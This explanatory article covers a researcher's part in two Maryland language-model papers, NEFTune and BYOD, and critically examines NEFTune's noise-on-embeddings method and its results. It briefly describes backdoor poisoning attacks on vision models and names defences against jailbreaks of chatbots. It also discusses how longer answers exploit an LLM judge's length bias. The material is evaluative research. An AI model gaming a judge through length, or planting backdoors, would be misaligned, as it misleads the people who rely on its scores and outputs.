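# Aniruddha Saha's language model papers at Maryland: NEFTune and Bring Your Own Data

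## Saha's part in the papers, and the ideas they rest on

Aniruddha Saha is a computer scientist who studies the security of machine learning systems. As a postdoctoral associate at the University of Maryland, College Park, Saha co-wrote two papers in 2023 on language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. One paper introduced NEFTune, a method that adds random noise to a model's inputs while training it to follow instructions. The other introduced Bring Your Own Data (BYOD), a way to measure a model's behaviour without a hand-labelled test set. Other people led both papers.

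Saha came to this work from computer vision. Saha's PhD, at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) under Hamed Pirsiavash, was about backdoor attacks. *Backdoor Attacks in Computer Vision* (Saha, 2022) describes how an attacker slips doctored examples into a model's training data, so that the trained model works normally until a trigger chosen by the attacker appears in an image. A self-driving car with such a model might run for days before failing to detect a pedestrian.

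The dissertation covers both attack and defence. In earlier attacks, the doctored images had a visible trigger and false labels, so a person checking the data could spot them. Saha and co-authors made doctored images that look ordinary and carry correct labels. They also attacked models that learn from unlabelled pictures. Doctoring 0.5% of the training images was enough to plant a backdoor with three of the training methods they tried, but not with two others. For defence, they designed "litmus" images, which an inspector feeds to a suspect model to tell from its outputs whether it has a backdoor.

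Tom Goldstein runs the College Park group where both language model papers were written. He was on the committee for Saha's defence in November 2022, according to UMBC's notice of the event, *PhD Defense* (2022). By April 2023 Saha was a postdoc at College Park. The group's member list, University of Maryland's *Current Students*, includes Saha among the former members as "a postdoc studying robust computer vision", with no mention of language.

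### Who did what

*Bring Your Own Data! Self-Supervised Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Jain, Saifullah and colleagues, 2023) came out in June 2023. Neel Jain and Khalid Saifullah are equal lead authors, and Saha is sixth of nine. The paper appeared at the First Conference on Language Modeling in 2024 as *Bring Your Own Data! Self-Sensitivity Evaluation for Large Language Models*, with the same authors in the same order. *NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) followed in October 2023 and appeared at ICLR 2024, one of the main machine learning conferences. Its equal lead authors are Neel Jain, Ping-yeh Chiang and Yuxin Wen, and Saha is tenth of thirteen.

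The NEFTune preprint ends with a statement of each author's contribution. Jain led the project, Chiang wrote critical parts of the training code, and Wen ran most of the experiments. Jonas Geiping and Goldstein, the last two authors, "developed the idea". Saha's credit, shared with Avi Schwarzschild and Micah Goldblum, is "Contributed to writing." The method's history fits this account of where the idea came from, since NEFTune takes its rule for scaling the noise partly from FreeLB, a training method from a 2019 paper that Goldstein co-wrote. The paper's first author, Chen Zhu, was also a member of the group.

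The main text and acknowledgements of the BYOD preprint have no such statement. Saha is sixth in a list of nine, and he could have done anything from running a set of experiments to commenting on the draft. Author order alone reveals little, since the people listed last on NEFTune supplied the idea, according to its statement.

A reader can infer only a little about a middle author's views from a paper. Signing it normally means accepting a share of responsibility for its results, but not necessarily holding every opinion in it. NEFTune closes with the opinion that language model researchers have focused on datasets and scale and neglected regularisation (changes to training that curb memorising), which computer vision researchers have studied for years. That opinion could have come from several of the thirteen authors. Saha is a vision researcher and contributed to the writing, but the University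 of Maryland list also gives computer vision as a field of Wen's and as Chiang's earlier one.

Slides from two of Saha's talks are online, both titled *Backdoor Attacks in Computer Vision*. Saha gave the first at Johns Hopkins University in May 2022 (Saha, 2022) and the second at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi in April 2023 (Saha, 2023), two months before BYOD appeared. The Delhi slides end with four directions for future work in trustworthy machine learning: robustness, fairness, privacy and explainability. They do not discuss large language models or alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as their developers and users intend. The talks are good evidence of an interest in robustness, meaning how well a model performs when someone tampers with its inputs or training data, but they do not show what Saha thinks about NEFTune, BYOD or AI safety in general.

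Saha also joined other language model projects at College Park. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested simple defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training. The defences included filtering out odd-looking prompts, rewording prompts, and training the model on attacks. The dblp bibliography's page *Aniruddha Saha* lists two more papers. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, is about how dependable watermarks are, which are hidden statistical patterns that mark a text as machine-written. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024), by Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, presents a detector of machine-written text that needs no training examples from the model whose text it is meant to detect. Saha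 is a middle author on all three.

### Tokens and embeddings

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "unhelpful" might become "un", "help" and "ful". The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers stored in a table. In LLaMA-2-7B, the Meta model that NEFTune uses most, each list has 4,096 numbers. If each list had only three, "cat" might be (0.2, −0.5, 0.9) and "kitten" (0.3, −0.4, 0.8), which are close because the two words appear in similar contexts.

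Embeddings matter here because, unlike tokens, they can change by small amounts. No word is one percent of the way from "cat" to "dog", but anyone with access to the model's inner workings can change the first number in the embedding for "cat" from 0.2 to 0.21, and the resulting vector will still be nearer to "cat" than to any other word. NEFTune changes embeddings, while BYOD changes the text itself, for instance by inserting a word, so it can also test some models that outsiders can reach only through a company's online service.

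### Instruction fine-tuning

A newly trained language model continues the text it is given, so it may not answer a question. Asked "Can you explain the basics of quantum computing?", it may well produce more exam questions, since questions often come in lists on the web. Instruction fine-tuning is a second, much shorter round of training that corrects this. Developers collect pairs of instructions and good responses, and adjust the model so that each response becomes more likely after its instruction.

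A language model can write the responses instead of people. To make Alpaca, a widely used collection that features heavily in the NEFTune experiments, Stanford researchers started from a small seed set of tasks and had an OpenAI model, Text-Davinci-003, generate new instructions and answers. Such collections are tiny compared with the text used in the first round of training. Jain and colleagues report that LLaMA-2 was trained on two trillion tokens, while the instruction sets they describe contain tens of thousands of examples. Jain and colleagues usually train on a set three times, and a model starts to memorise when it goes through a small set repeatedly.

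### Overfitting and regularisation

A model overfits when it learns the particular wording of its training examples at the expense of what carries over to new ones. Suppose one training pair asks for three primary colours and gives the response "The three primary colours are red, blue and yellow." An overfitted model will reproduce that sentence exactly and do worse when someone asks which paints a beginner should buy.

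Fine-tuning can teach a model habits subtler than a particular sentence. Alpaca's responses average about 270 characters, so a model trained on them may learn to stop after two or three sentences whatever the question, though nobody intended this. NEFTune suggests that ordinary fine-tuning may instill similar quirks of formatting, wording and length.

The usual way to detect overfitting is to compare the model's loss, a measure of its error, on the training examples with its loss on examples it has not seen. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.6 on its training set and 1.3 on new text. The wide gap suggests overfitting. If a change to the training procedure moves those figures to 0.9 and 1.2, the model fits its training examples less closely but predicts new text slightly better. Any change meant to have that effect is called regularisation. Dropout, for example, switches off a random part of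 the network at each training step so that the model cannot rely too heavily on any one part. People who train image classifiers flip and crop the images for much the same reason, and adding noise to the embeddings is a similar technique.

### Log-perplexity

The loss in the last paragraph has a precise meaning for language models, and BYOD uses the same quantity as a measuring instrument. At each point in a text the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If the token that actually follows had probability p, the model's "surprise" at it is −log p: zero for a certainty, and larger the less likely the token was. Log-perplexity is the average of this over a text of T tokens:

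log-perplexity = −(1/T) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T)

If the model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their surprises, using natural logarithms, are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, which average 1.39. Raising e to that average gives a perplexity of 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Jain and colleagues, in the BYOD paper, apply this to facts. One of their sentences begins "April is the fourth month of the year", and they make it false by adding "not" after "is". A model that has learned the order of the months might give "fourth" a probability of 0.6 in the true sentence (a surprise of 0.51) and only 0.1 in the false one (a surprise of 2.30). These figures are invented, but Jain and colleagues make the same comparison over whole sentences. Low log-perplexity means only that the model gave the text a high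 probability, so a falsehood that appears often enough on the web will also score low.

### The AlpacaEval win rate

Surprise is a poor measure of the quality of a chatbot's answer, because a question may have many good answers in different words. NEFTune therefore relies mainly on AlpacaEval, a test in which one language model judges another. In the version it used, the tested model answers 805 instructions drawn from several public collections. The judge, usually OpenAI's GPT-4, compares each answer with one from Text-Davinci-003 and picks the better one. The win rate is the share of comparisons the tested model wins. A model that wins 483 of the 805 has a win rate of 60%, and a rate of 50% would put it level with Text-Davinci-003.

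Jain and colleagues defend the choice by pointing to high agreement between AlpacaEval and human raters, which the test's creators checked against 20,000 human judgements. But their own results vary widely with the judge. LLaMA-2-7B, after ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca, has a win rate of 29.8% when GPT-4 is the judge and 48.3% when ChatGPT is, against the same reference. Win rates from the two judges should therefore never be compared with each other. Jain and colleagues used ChatGPT as a cheaper first screen to decide which models to evaluate with GPT-4.

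### Benchmark contamination

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and it measures ability only if the model has not already seen them. Contamination means that some of those questions were in the training data. Suppose a model would score 60 on a test of 100 questions it had never seen. If its training data included 20 of the questions with their answers, and it would otherwise have missed 8 of those 20, it now scores 68 without having become more capable at anything else. This resembles overfitting, except that memorisation raises the test score instead of lowering it, because the memorised examples are in the test.

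Test questions can end up in a model's training data without any intent to cheat. Jain and colleagues point out in BYOD that test sets are on public sites such as GitHub, where the bots that gather training text can pick them up, and that developers do not reliably remove them afterwards. TriviaQA, a general knowledge benchmark that BYOD uses for comparison, includes the question "A sterlet is what type of creature?" (it is a kind of sturgeon). A model may answer correctly because it has a broad knowledge of fish or because its training data included that question and its answer, and the score is the same either way. Jain and colleagues suggest running the BYOD tests on text too new for any model to have trained on, such as the latest news articles. This is practical because their method doesn't need people to write questions or mark answers.

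## How NEFTune adds noise, and what its authors measured

NEFTune adds one operation to ordinary instruction fine-tuning. At each training step, the software takes a small batch of instructions with their responses and looks up the embedding of every token. It then draws a random number between −1 and 1 for every entry of every embedding, shrinks the numbers by the same factor, and adds them to the embeddings. As in ordinary fine-tuning, the model then predicts the response, here from the noisy embeddings, and the training algorithm updates the model's parameters. The software draws new noise at each step, so a model trained on a dataset three times gets three slightly different versions of each example. The software adds no noise when someone uses the finished model.

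As a formula:

noisy embeddings = embeddings + α/√(L × d) × ε

Here ε stands for the random numbers, L is the number of tokens in the text, and d is the number of entries in each embedding. The person training the model chooses the noise scale α, which Jain and colleagues set to 5, 10 or 15 in their main experiments.

### A worked example

Dividing by √(L × d) keeps the total amount of noise the same for texts of any length. A text has L × d entries in all, and the square of a random number between −1 and 1 averages 1/3. The length of the noise vector for the whole text (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is therefore about √(L × d/3) before shrinking, and α/√3 afterwards. For LLaMA-2-7B, where d is 4,096, α = 5 gives these figures:

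| | Text of 512 tokens | Text of 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible change to one entry | 0.0035 | 0.0098 |
| Typical length of the noise on one token | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Typical length of the noise on the whole text | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Since the total noise is fixed, each token of the short text gets almost three times as much as each token of the long one.

The paper's formula and the sample code on the project's GitHub page define L differently. Software that processes several texts at once pads the shorter ones with blank tokens until all are equally long. In the paper, L is the length of each text before padding, but the sample code uses the padded length. If a 64-token example shares a batch with a 512-token one, the code changes the shorter example's embedding entries by at most 0.0035 instead of 0.0098, and the noise on its real tokens has a total length of about 1.0 instead of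 2.9. Anyone who copies the sample code therefore gets weaker noise on short examples, and how much weaker depends on the longest text in the batch.

Noise of this size shifts each embedding slightly but almost never turns one word into another. LLaMA-2's embedding table has 32,000 rows, one per token, according to *Inside LLaMA 2* (2023), a technical tour. Jain and colleagues added noise to 5,200 Alpaca examples and looked up which row was nearest to each noisy embedding. Up to α = 15, the nearest row was always the original token's. They also tried every token in the vocabulary on its own, and at most 0.4% ended up nearer to a different token.

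### The earlier method, FreeLB

The scaling rule comes from work on adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs altered to make it fail. This usually makes image classifiers less accurate on ordinary images, but several researchers had found the opposite for language models. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) built on that finding. Like NEFTune, it starts with small random noise on the embeddings. It then works out which change to the noise would raise the model's loss most, moves the noise in that direction, and repeats this two or three times before updating the model. FreeLB raised the score of BERT-base, a small language model of the time, from 78.3 to 79.4 on GLUE, a set of language understanding tests.

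NEFTune keeps FreeLB's random starting noise but skips the search for harmful noise, so it doesn't need the extra passes through the network. It also worked better in the one comparison that Jain and colleagues report. They trained LLaMA-1-7B on Evol-Instruct, a set of 70,000 instructions that ChatGPT made by rewriting Alpaca's into harder ones. With ChatGPT as the judge, the AlpacaEval win rate was 62.3% after ordinary training, 63.5% with FreeLB (after the team tuned its settings) and 67.5% with NEFTune.

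### Results on AlpacaEval

The main experiment trained LLaMA-2-7B on four datasets. Besides Alpaca and Evol-Instruct, these were ShareGPT, about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to share, and OpenPlatypus, 25,000 questions mostly about science and logic. In the version published at ICLR 2024, Jain and colleagues ran each experiment three times with different random seeds. These are the win rates with GPT-4 as the judge, with the variation between runs:

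| Training data | Ordinary fine-tuning | NEFTune | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 29.9 ± 0.4 | 65.7 ± 0.5 | 35.8 |
| Evol-Instruct | 70.2 ± 0.1 | 80.4 ± 0.5 | 10.2 |
| ShareGPT | 70.6 ± 1.4 | 76.2 ± 0.7 | 5.7 |
| OpenPlatypus | 61.0 ± 1.5 | 70.0 ± 0.5 | 9.0 |
| Average | 57.9 | 73.1 | 15.2 |

All four gains are much larger than the variation between runs. Alpaca accounts for a large part of the average, and without it the mean gain is about 8 points. Ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca also scores lowest of the four, which left the most room for improvement.

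The repeated runs noticeably changed one figure, the ShareGPT gain. It was 7.5 points in the October 2023 preprint, which reported a single run of each experiment. The abstract of the conference paper by Jain and colleagues still gives that gain as 8% and the Alpaca figures as 29.79% and 64.69%, which are from the single runs.

The gains also depend on the judge. Jain and colleagues compared three models on all four datasets with ChatGPT as judge. Their paper shows the full comparison only as a bar chart, but *SymNoise* (Yadav and Singh, 2023), a follow-up that proposes a different kind of noise, gives the numbers. NEFTune raises LLaMA-2-7B's score from 63.5% to 64.2% when the model is trained on ShareGPT. OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, goes from 45.7% to 45.8% on OpenPlatypus but gains 7 points on Alpaca.

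NEFTune also improved larger models. On Evol-Instruct, with GPT-4 judging, it raised the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2's score from 72.6% to 82.0% and the 70-billion-parameter model's from 75.0% to 88.8%. The 70B result comes from one dataset and one noise level, α = 15, because Jain and colleagues lacked the computing power to try others. They also trained LLaMA-2-Chat, which Meta had already refined with human feedback. It scored 71.4% as released, 74.4% after ordinary training on Evol-Instruct, and 81.7% with NEFTune.

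Gains were smaller with QLoRA, a low-memory form of fine-tuning that compresses the model's parameters to four bits each and trains only a small set of added parameters. With ChatGPT as judge, the best NEFTune setting raised the 7B model from 26.7% to 31.4% on Alpaca, and the 13B model from 32.0% to 42.2%. Jain and colleagues suggest that the compression, or training for one pass instead of three, may explain the smaller gains.

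The QLoRA results for a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA-1 model differ between the two versions of the paper:

| Version | No noise | α = 5 | α = 10 | α = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, 2023 | 41.06 | 41.12 | 43.11 | 41.99 |
| ICLR, 2024 | 31.99 | 35.16 | 36.89 | 35.03 |

For the 30B model, the best gain is 2 points in the preprint and 5 in the published paper. According to the preprint, Jain and colleagues doubled the batch size and halved the learning rate for this model. The published paper omits that sentence, so they may have repeated the runs with the standard settings. But the new no-noise score matches the 13B model's on the same dataset to two decimal places, which could be a copying error. Until someone settles which figures are right, the 30B results are weak evidence either way.

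### Scores that stayed flat

A model could gain on AlpacaEval while losing knowledge or reasoning ability. To check for this, Jain and colleagues ran four multiple-choice benchmarks: ARC (school science), HellaSwag (picking the sensible continuation of a passage), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). They tested LLaMA-2-7B after training on Alpaca, Evol-Instruct and OpenPlatypus, and LLaMA-1-7B after training on Evol-Instruct. Scores were about the same with and without noise in every case.

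This is reassuring about side effects, but it also limits what we can conclude from the win rates. If a model's AlpacaEval win rate rises from 30% to 66% but it answers no more exam questions correctly, it has probably learned to present what it knows differently, for instance by giving longer answers, as NEFTune models do.

In the preprint's introduction, Jain and colleagues concluded from such results that NEFTune "seems to be a free lunch for LLM fine-tuning". They cut that sentence from the published paper and added one to the abstract clarifying that the gains are in conversation, not on traditional benchmarks. The "free lunch" line is still on the GitHub page.

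### Choosing the noise level

For most models, Jain and colleagues trained at α = 5, 10 and 15 and reported the best result on AlpacaEval with ChatGPT as judge. They used the same 805 instructions for the headline results, usually with GPT-4 as judge. Choosing the best of three runs on the test itself slightly favours NEFTune, even if noise has no effect, because ordinary fine-tuning gets only one run.

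The paper gives enough detail to estimate how much selecting the best noise level matters. For LLaMA-2-7B on Alpaca, the three noise levels score 62.6%, 61.2% and 61.9% with ChatGPT judging, against 48.3% without noise. All three also beat ordinary training by at least 3 points on Evol-Instruct and OpenPlatypus, so with full fine-tuning the selection probably adds a point or two at most. The selection matters more with QLoRA, where the gains are small. The 7B model's best QLoRA gain on Alpaca is 4.7 points, but the average over the three noise levels is 3.0.

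The published appendix includes a much wider sweep, for LLaMA-1-7B on Alpaca with ChatGPT as judge:

| α | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate (%) | 48.5 | 47.7 | 49.7 | 58.3 | 62.0 | 57.5 | 0.0 |

Noise at α = 1 or below has almost no effect. The useful range is wide, since even α = 50 gives a gain of 9 points, but at α = 100 the model never wins a comparison.

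The shape of the noise seems to matter less than its size. Jain and colleagues found that Gaussian (bell-curve) noise scored 1.6 to 2.5 points lower than uniform noise at α = 5, but *Understanding and Improving Noisy Embedding Techniques in Instruction Finetuning* (Yadav, 2025) finds the two comparable. The results may differ because standard Gaussian draws, scaled by the same factor, give a noise vector about 1.7 times as long as uniform draws do, so the same α would add more noise in the Gaussian case.

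Reproducing the results also requires the right text-generation settings. Jain and colleagues always picked the most probable next token, with a penalty of 1.2 on tokens already used. They warn that without the penalty the output can degenerate.

### Does NEFTune reduce overfitting?

Jain and colleagues propose that noise makes the model overfit less to the quirks of the training responses and draw more on what it learned before fine-tuning. They tested this on LLaMA-2-7B trained on Alpaca. With the noise switched off, the NEFTune model had a clearly higher loss on Alpaca than the ordinary model, and a slightly lower loss on Evol-Instruct, which neither model had trained on. Regularisation should produce this pattern, but Evol-Instruct is not a fully independent test because ChatGPT built it from Alpaca's instructions.

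They also gave both models instructions from the training set and measured how closely the answers matched the training responses. One measure, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. Suppose the training response is "The three primary colours are red, blue and yellow" and the model answers "Red, blue and yellow are the primary colours." The longest shared sequence is the four words "red, blue and yellow", which gives a score of about 0.47 in the usual version of the measure. An exact copy scores 1. The NEFTune model's answers scored much lower than the ordinary model's on ROUGE-L, and also lower on BLEU, which counts shared runs of up to four words. Part of the drop may come from length alone, since both scores normally fall when an answer is longer than the text it is compared with.

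In the published appendix, Jain and colleagues repeated the copying test with noise added while the model was answering, and much of the training text came back. The NEFTune model had therefore memorised many of the responses, but reproduced them mainly when its input was noisy, as it had been throughout fine-tuning. Consistent with this, Jain and colleagues note on the GitHub page that the two models' losses can be very close during training, and that the gap should appear once the noise is off. NEFTune seems mainly to make memorised text harder to bring out with ordinary inputs, and does less to prevent memorising.

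Two other results in the paper are hard to reconcile with a simple overfitting explanation. If ordinary fine-tuning does badly because it overfits, other forms of regularisation should help at least a little. Jain and colleagues tried three strengths each of dropout in the model's attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, and weight decay, which pulls the model's parameters towards zero. The best win rates were 47.8% with dropout and 48.0% with weight decay, against 48.5% with neither and 61.9% with NEFTune. This also weakens the paper's closing argument that language model researchers should pay more attention to regularisation in general, since neither standard technique improved the win rate.

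The other result concerns the number of passes through the data. More passes give a model more chance to memorise, so the benefit of noise should grow. For LLaMA-2-7B on Alpaca, with ChatGPT judging, it shrinks:

| Passes through the data | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 40.5 | 48.3 | 48.9 | 48.6 | 47.5 |
| NEFTune | 55.1 | 62.6 | 62.2 | 60.5 | 58.1 |
| Gain | 14.6 | 14.3 | 13.3 | 11.9 | 10.7 |

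The gain is largest after one pass through the data, before any example repeats. Noise may still be preventing a quicker kind of overfitting, to the style and length of Alpaca's answers, which a model can learn in a single pass.

Jain and colleagues also froze parts of LLaMA-2-7B during training to see where the effect arises. Freezing the embedding table barely changed the win rate (61.1% against 62.6%), and freezing the output layer also had little effect. So the benefit does not depend on training the embedding table. With the attention blocks frozen, the win rate was 22.2%, the same as with no fine-tuning. This is weak evidence about the effect of noise, because there is no matching result for ordinary fine-tuning with those blocks frozen.

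Among the paper's limitations, Jain and colleagues write that "we do not have a conclusive understanding of why NEFTune works". Yadav and Singh call its mechanics "somewhat enigmatic" and build their own method around curvature, meaning how sharply the loss bends as the embeddings change. *PRISM* (2026), which presents another method that uses noise, includes a proof of the underlying idea. For small random noise that averages zero,

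average loss with noise ≈ loss without noise + ½ × σ² × curvature

where σ² is the variance of each noise entry (α²/(3 × L × d) in NEFTune) and curvature is the sum of the loss's second derivatives over the entries that receive noise. The slope of the loss has no effect on average, because a step one way cancels a step the other way. Suppose two versions of a model both have a loss of 1.0 on an example, but moving an embedding slightly in either direction raises the loss to 1.3 in the first version and only 1.05 in the second. Training with noise will favour the second, whose predictions are steadier.

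A model steadied in this way should give similar answers with and without noise, but the copying experiment showed a large difference. If the NEFTune model's loss on its training responses is lower with noise than without, the loss there has negative curvature on average, unless the noise is too large for the approximation to hold. Smoothing may be part of the explanation, but it does not account for the copying result.

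## Whether NEFTune's gains held up, and what it does to safety

The main doubt about NEFTune's results concerns length. Models trained with it write longer answers, and AlpacaEval's judge tends to pick the longer of two answers. Jain and colleagues give these average lengths, in characters, for LLaMA-2-7B:

| Training data | Responses in the training data | Answers after ordinary fine-tuning | Answers after NEFTune | Increase |
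|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 270 | 375 | 1,062 | ×2.8 |
| Evol-Instruct | 1,356 | 864 | 1,404 | ×1.6 |
| OpenPlatypus | 649 | 1,101 | 1,694 | ×1.5 |
| ShareGPT | 1,277 | 1,011 | 1,497 | ×1.5 |

The datasets with larger increases in answer length also had larger gains in win rate, and Alpaca had by far the largest of both. But there are only four datasets, and the 70-billion-parameter model doesn't fit the pattern. Its answers grew only from 852 to 1,241 characters, but its win rate rose by almost 14 points.

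Jain and colleagues see the longer answers as a side effect of less overfitting to the length of the training responses. That explanation fits Alpaca, whose training responses are short, better than it fits Evol-Instruct. On Evol-Instruct, the model trained without noise gives much shorter answers than the training responses, and adding noise brings them up to about the same length. Noise lengthened the answers on all four datasets, whether the training responses were long or short.

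### Asking for longer answers, and forcing them

To test whether length alone explains the gain, Jain and colleagues made an ordinary model write more. They used LLaMA-1-7B trained on Alpaca, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Model | Win rate (%) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.4 | 375 |
| Asked for a comprehensive answer | 42.1 | 495 |
| Asked for a long answer | 44.8 | 614 |
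| Asked for a long and comprehensive answer | 48.0 | 621 |
| Forced to write at least 250 tokens | 38.6 | 1,110 |
| NEFTune | 62.0 | 1,058 |

The NEFTune paper concludes that length cannot account for the whole improvement. But the best prompt produced answers only about 60% as long as NEFTune's. It achieved just over half of NEFTune's gain with just over a third of the extra length, so the prompted model might have caught up with answers as long as NEFTune's.

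The forced answers were long enough but unnatural, because the software blocked the token that ends an answer until the model had written 250 tokens. A model that had answered "Paris" to a question about the capital of France would have had to keep writing for another paragraph or two. A judge may well mark down such padding while still favouring answers that are naturally long.

The table's 61.99% for NEFTune may also be wrong. The paper attributes it to GPT-4, but the published appendix gives the same score for LLaMA-1-7B with ChatGPT as judge. If someone copied the wrong number, the table mixes scores from two judges. The gap would probably remain, because the two judges' scores for the corresponding LLaMA-2 model are only about 2 points apart.

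Comparing noise levels gives better evidence that the gains don't come from length alone. For LLaMA-2-7B on Alpaca, with ChatGPT judging, answers averaged 1,062 characters at α = 5 and 820 at α = 15, yet the win rates were almost equal (62.6% and 61.9%). Gaussian noise gave the longest answers, at 1,371 characters, and a slightly lower win rate of 60.9%. Extra length beyond roughly 800 characters therefore seems to add little.

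However, the same judge also gave 62.6% to a model trained on Evol-Instruct without noise, and that model's answers averaged 864 characters. NEFTune may have had roughly the same effect on the Alpaca model as training it on a dataset with fuller responses.

The gain also varies with how the model generates text. Jain and colleagues tried five generation settings on the Evol-Instruct models, again with ChatGPT as judge. The gain was largest, at 5.0 points, when the model always chose the most probable token, as in the main experiments. It was 1.7 points with the more random settings that Meta recommends for LLaMA-2.

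### Human raters and repetition

Jain and colleagues also compared answers themselves. For each of 140 AlpacaEval instructions, they looked at two answers in random order, one from a LLaMA-2 model trained on Alpaca with noise and one from a model trained without it. They preferred the NEFTune answer 88 times and the ordinary one 30 times, with 22 draws, so NEFTune won 74.6% of the comparisons that weren't draws.

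A margin that wide is very unlikely to be chance, but the raters had a stake in the result because they invented NEFTune. The random order did little to hide which answer was which, since one model's answers were usually much longer. People often prefer longer answers too, so the comparison does not remove the length effect. When GPT-4 judged the same pairs, NEFTune won 92.8%, considerably more than with the human raters.

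Longer answers could also be repetitive. To check, Jain and colleagues used a diversity score from the group's watermark paper, which combines how often sequences of two, three and four words recur. A higher score means more varied text. The scores barely changed with noise, at 15.97 against 16.41 on Alpaca, for example.

The repetition check covers only the start of each answer. Longer texts naturally repeat more, so the team cut every answer to a fixed length, 50 words for the Alpaca models. NEFTune's answers there average 169 words, so the check left out most of the additional text. All the models also generated text with a penalty on repeated tokens. The result shows that the openings are no more repetitive, but not that the rest of the answer adds anything new.

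### Removing length from the score

AlpacaEval's makers later added a correction for length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) explains that they had originally left length alone because human raters showed a similar preference for longer answers. Once model developers began competing on the public leaderboard, it became clear that these developers could exploit the judge's preference far more than a human's.

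The correction uses a statistical model of the judge's choices:

probability of winning = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The model term represents how good the tested model is compared with the reference model, and the instruction term represents how hard each instruction is. The length term depends on how much the two answers differ in length, and levels off when the difference is large. Dubois and colleagues fit these terms to the judge's choices, then set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate to estimate how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the reference model's.

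Suppose a model is exactly as good as the reference model but writes longer answers, and the length term is 0.76. Its raw win rate would be about 68%, and removing the length term would lower it to 50%.

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues asked a GPT-4 model to be either concise or detailed. Its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its corrected rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking of models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on pairs of answers, raising the correlation from 0.94 to 0.98.

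Some sensitivity to length remains. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's corrected score between 23% and 29% by changing only the requested length. The correction could also go too far, because longer answers often contain more information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* splits the win rate into the amount of information in an answer, which depends on length, and qualities such as correctness, which do not. If NEFTune's longer answers include useful details, a length correction would discount part of a real benefit.

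A corrected score would still address the doubt about NEFTune most directly. Jain and colleagues ran their first experiments before the correction existed. The two later studies described next both include NEFTune but report only raw win rates.

### Tests by other researchers

In the most informative outside test, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) trained models on data that already led them to write long answers. For *Long Is More for Alignment*, they picked the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses, had GPT-3.5-Turbo improve them, and trained three models on the result, with and without NEFTune. They evaluated the models on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10, and on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, so its win rates are much lower than those in the NEFTune paper.

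| Model | Win rate without noise (%) | Win rate with NEFTune (%) | Length without noise | Length with NEFTune | MT-Bench without noise | MT-Bench with NEFTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6.00 | 7.88 | 1,732 | 1,801 | 4.18 | 4.28 |
| Llama-2-13B | 8.44 | 8.76 | 1,646 | 1,582 | 6.09 | 5.98 |
| Mistral-7B | 11.74 | 11.94 | 1,170 | 1,199 | 6.00 | 6.18 |

NEFTune hardly changed the length of the answers here, and it hardly changed the win rate for two of the three models. With 805 instructions, a win rate near 10% has a standard error of about one point, so those gains of 0.2 and 0.3 points could easily be chance. We would expect this if most of NEFTune's benefit came from longer, fuller answers. But the 7B model improved by almost a third at nearly the same length, which suggests NEFTune sometimes helps in another way. Zhao and colleagues take the small gains on the other two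 models as a sign of how much the training data matters.

Their results also show that length alone does not guarantee a high score. Llama-2-7B trained on all 52,000 Alpaca examples wrote answers of 586 characters and won 2.74% of comparisons. Trained on the 1,000 longest examples, before GPT-3.5-Turbo improved them, it wrote 1,810 characters and won 3.16%. The model learned to write longer answers from its training data, rather than being forced to as in the NEFTune paper, but tripling the length raised its win rate by less than half a percentage point. The stronger reference model may explain part of this, since a weak model has little chance of beating it.

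The other study is about SymNoise, a NEFTune variant that uses each training example twice. It adds a random pattern of equal-sized positive and negative steps to the embeddings of one copy and subtracts the same pattern from those of the other. Yadav reports a win rate of 69.0% for LLaMA-2-7B on Alpaca, against NEFTune's 64.7%. Gaussian noise, scaled to the same strength as NEFTune's, scored 65.0%.

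Yadav and Singh say they took the scores for NEFTune and ordinary fine-tuning in their 2023 SymNoise preprint from the original paper, so SymNoise does not independently replicate NEFTune. Its advantage over NEFTune is also hard to interpret. SymNoise's answers on Alpaca are even longer than NEFTune's (1,186 characters against 1,062), and the model processes twice as many texts at each training step. They do not test NEFTune with two separate draws of noise per example, which would show whether the opposite signs of SymNoise's noise matter or just the second copy.

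The strength of the noise is also unclear, because the later paper divides it by √3 and the preprint does not, yet both report the same SymNoise scores.

Evidence on tasks other than chat is thinner. *Beyond Fine-tuning* (2024), a study of language models for medicine, tried NEFTune as a replacement for ordinary instruction fine-tuning on clinical tasks and found that α = 5 worked best. This result helps with choosing a noise level, but not with deciding whether to add noise at all. The formula printed in the study also takes the square root of α, which would make the noise less than half as strong as NEFTune's at α = 5.

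### Adoption

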